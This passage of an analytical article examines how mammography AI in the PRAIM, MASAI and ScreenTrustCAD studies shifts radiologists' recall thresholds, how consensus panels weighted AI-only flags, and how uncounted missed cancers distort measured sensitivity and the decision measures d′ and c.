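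AI's effect on recall seems to vary with age. In PRAIM, AI reduced recalls by 5% among women in their fifties and increased them by 4% among women in their sixties, although the increase could be due to chance. In MASAI, false positives were more common with AI among women aged 60 and over. A threshold shift that depends on the AI's output would produce this pattern if the AI gives higher scores to older women, who have more cancer. A programme's overall recall rate would then combine a fall among younger women with a rise among older women.

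### Stockholm panels and flags from AI alone

In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, AI worked as an independent third reader (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI or either radiologist flagged a mammogram, it went to the usual consensus discussion, where the panel could see all the AI's information.

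| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus discussions | 4,104 | 6,002 | +46% |
| Recalls | 1,629 | 1,716 | +5% |
| Cancers | 250 | 269 | +8% |

Sending every case the AI flagged to discussion greatly lowered the first-stage threshold, but the panels dismissed nearly all the additional cases, and the final false-positive rate rose by only 0.02 on the z scale. Dembrower and colleagues calculated that replacing one radiologist with AI would have increased discussions by 21%, reduced recalls by 4%, and raised the number of cancers found from 250 to 261.

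The panels treated AI flags very differently from human flags. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the figures from a later analysis of 54,991 women.

| Flagged by | Recalled by the panel | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
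| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panels may have demanded much more evidence when only the AI had flagged a case, which would explain the difference between 22% and 3.4%. But an ordinary threshold would also produce few recalls and a high yield if the AI's flags were a mixture of obviously harmless spots and a few cancers that anyone would recognise once they saw the mark.

A better comparison uses all the flagged women, including those the panels did not recall. Multiplying the two columns shows that the panels found cancer in about 1.0% of women flagged only by the AI, twice the 0.5% among those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet they were about a third as likely to recall the women flagged only by the AI. Any cancers among women who were not recalled would raise both figures, and could raise the AI figure more because the panels dismissed a larger share of its flags.

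Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the panels leaned towards "no recall" for AI-only flags because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't explain the difference from cases flagged by only one radiologist, since two readers, the other radiologist and the AI, had not flagged those either. However, a panel could include the radiologist who had raised the concern, whereas nobody on it had raised an AI-only flag.

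AuntMinnie quotes the researchers' caution that the cases flagged by AI may have had signs that were less obvious to a radiologist, in which case mistrust need not explain the panels' decisions. Some of the AI's advantage also came from in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports invasive cancer in 13% of women recalled after an AI flag and 3.07% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. Per flagged woman, the rates are roughly 0.6% and 0.4%, a much smaller difference. The panels probably gave AI flags too little weight, as the 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays did with AI probabilities, but the size of the error depends on how much finding an in situ cancer is worth.

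In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023), extra reviews of cases flagged by AI led to 70 more recalls and detected 24 more cancers. Reviewers recalled about 3% of the women whose cases they reviewed and found cancer in about 1%.

### Triage and the expected number of cancers

AI could also change thresholds by changing which mammograms a radiologist sees. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes Jeremy Wolfe's calculation. If 0.4% of screened women have cancer and AI removes half of all screened women's mammograms as normal, prevalence among the remaining women rises to only 0.8%, even if the AI removes no cancers. Wolfe asks whether radiologists would behave as if prevalence had risen much more.

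Doubling the odds of cancer justifies lowering the threshold by ln(2) ÷ d′, which is 0.25 for a d′ of 2.8. Radiologists would have trouble learning this from experience. At 50 examinations an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would encounter a cancer every two and a half hours on average instead of every five, and would learn which cases were cancer only after further tests. But a radiologist who knows that AI has removed the easy cases might expect far more cancer than 0.8% and recall too many women. None of the three studies measured how much cancer the radiologists expected.

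The justified threshold also depends on how the AI sorts the cases. MASAI's high-risk group was small enough that radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of the women in it (about 7%), which justified a much lower threshold for that group. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in 1.6% of the examinations that the AI did not label "normal", compared with 0.6% of all examinations.

Low-scoring examinations may be a bigger problem. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7 in MASAI's interim results, radiologists found six cancers, or about one in 5,000. Most of the trial's radiologists read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so one who read only low-scoring examinations could expect to find about one cancer a year. The prevalence effect predicts that radiologists reading such a list will set a conservative threshold and miss more cancers, and in MASAI these examinations had no second reader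 to catch the misses.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would happen if nobody read the "normal" examinations. The detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and the recall rate would be 15% lower. The calculation assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining examinations exactly as before, and Wolfe's question is a reason to doubt this.

### Cancers that nobody has found

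All these studies can count false positives well because recalled women have further tests, but missed cancers are much harder to count. ScreenTrustCAD cannot give an absolute sensitivity because women with negative screens had no biopsy, and PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers. MASAI counted cancers that appeared within about two years. However, a missed cancer that grows slowly may appear only at a later screen or never cause symptoms, and the woman counts as healthy until someone finds it.

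Counting only interval cancers as misses can substantially distort measured sensitivity, as happened with in situ cancers in MASAI. The AI arm found 68 and the control arm 45, yet measured sensitivity for in situ cancer was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, according to Allegretto. In situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so most of those the control arm missed did not appear as interval cancers and were not counted.

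Random assignment should have given the two arms nearly equal numbers of cancers, but two years later doctors had found 420 in the AI arm and 355 in the control arm. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 50, so the control arm probably still contained undetected cancers. The next table shows how d′ and c change with the number of cancers assumed to have been present.

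| Cancers assumed present | H, without and with AI | d′, without and with AI | c, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those found (355 and 420) | 0.74, 0.80 | 2.82, 3.04 | 0.77, 0.66 |
| 420 in each arm | 0.62, 0.80 | 2.50, 3.04 | 0.93, 0.66 |
| 600 in each arm | 0.44, 0.56 | 2.02, 2.34 | 1.17, 1.01 |

In every row, d′ is higher and c is lower with AI, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain. But the value of c for the AI arm varies by 0.35 depending on the assumption, three times the difference between the arms in the first row. Values of c from different screening programmes are therefore comparable only if the studies waited equally long for missed cancers to appear. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), which followed British women for 39 months, the first radiologist's sensitivity was 43.7%, compared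 with 73.8% in MASAI. Part of that gap must come from the longer follow-up and from counting one radiologist instead of two.

A longer wait also adds cancers that no radiologist could have found at the original screen, whatever their threshold. Gommers cites studies in which 17% to 58% of interval cancers were visible in hindsight on the earlier mammogram, and reviewers judged that radiologists had missed 14% to 35%.

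Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, up to about 10% of those detected according to Gommers, and each one raises measured sensitivity. This matters for MASAI because most of its rise in sensitivity came from extra detections. The AI arm had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, a reduction that could be due to chance. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%.

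Lång's team plans to study the next round of screening. If many more cancers appear in the control arm than in the AI arm, the AI arm's extra detections were mostly cancers found earlier. Otherwise, some of those detections would probably never have caused harm, and the AI arm's higher d′ overstates the benefit to women.
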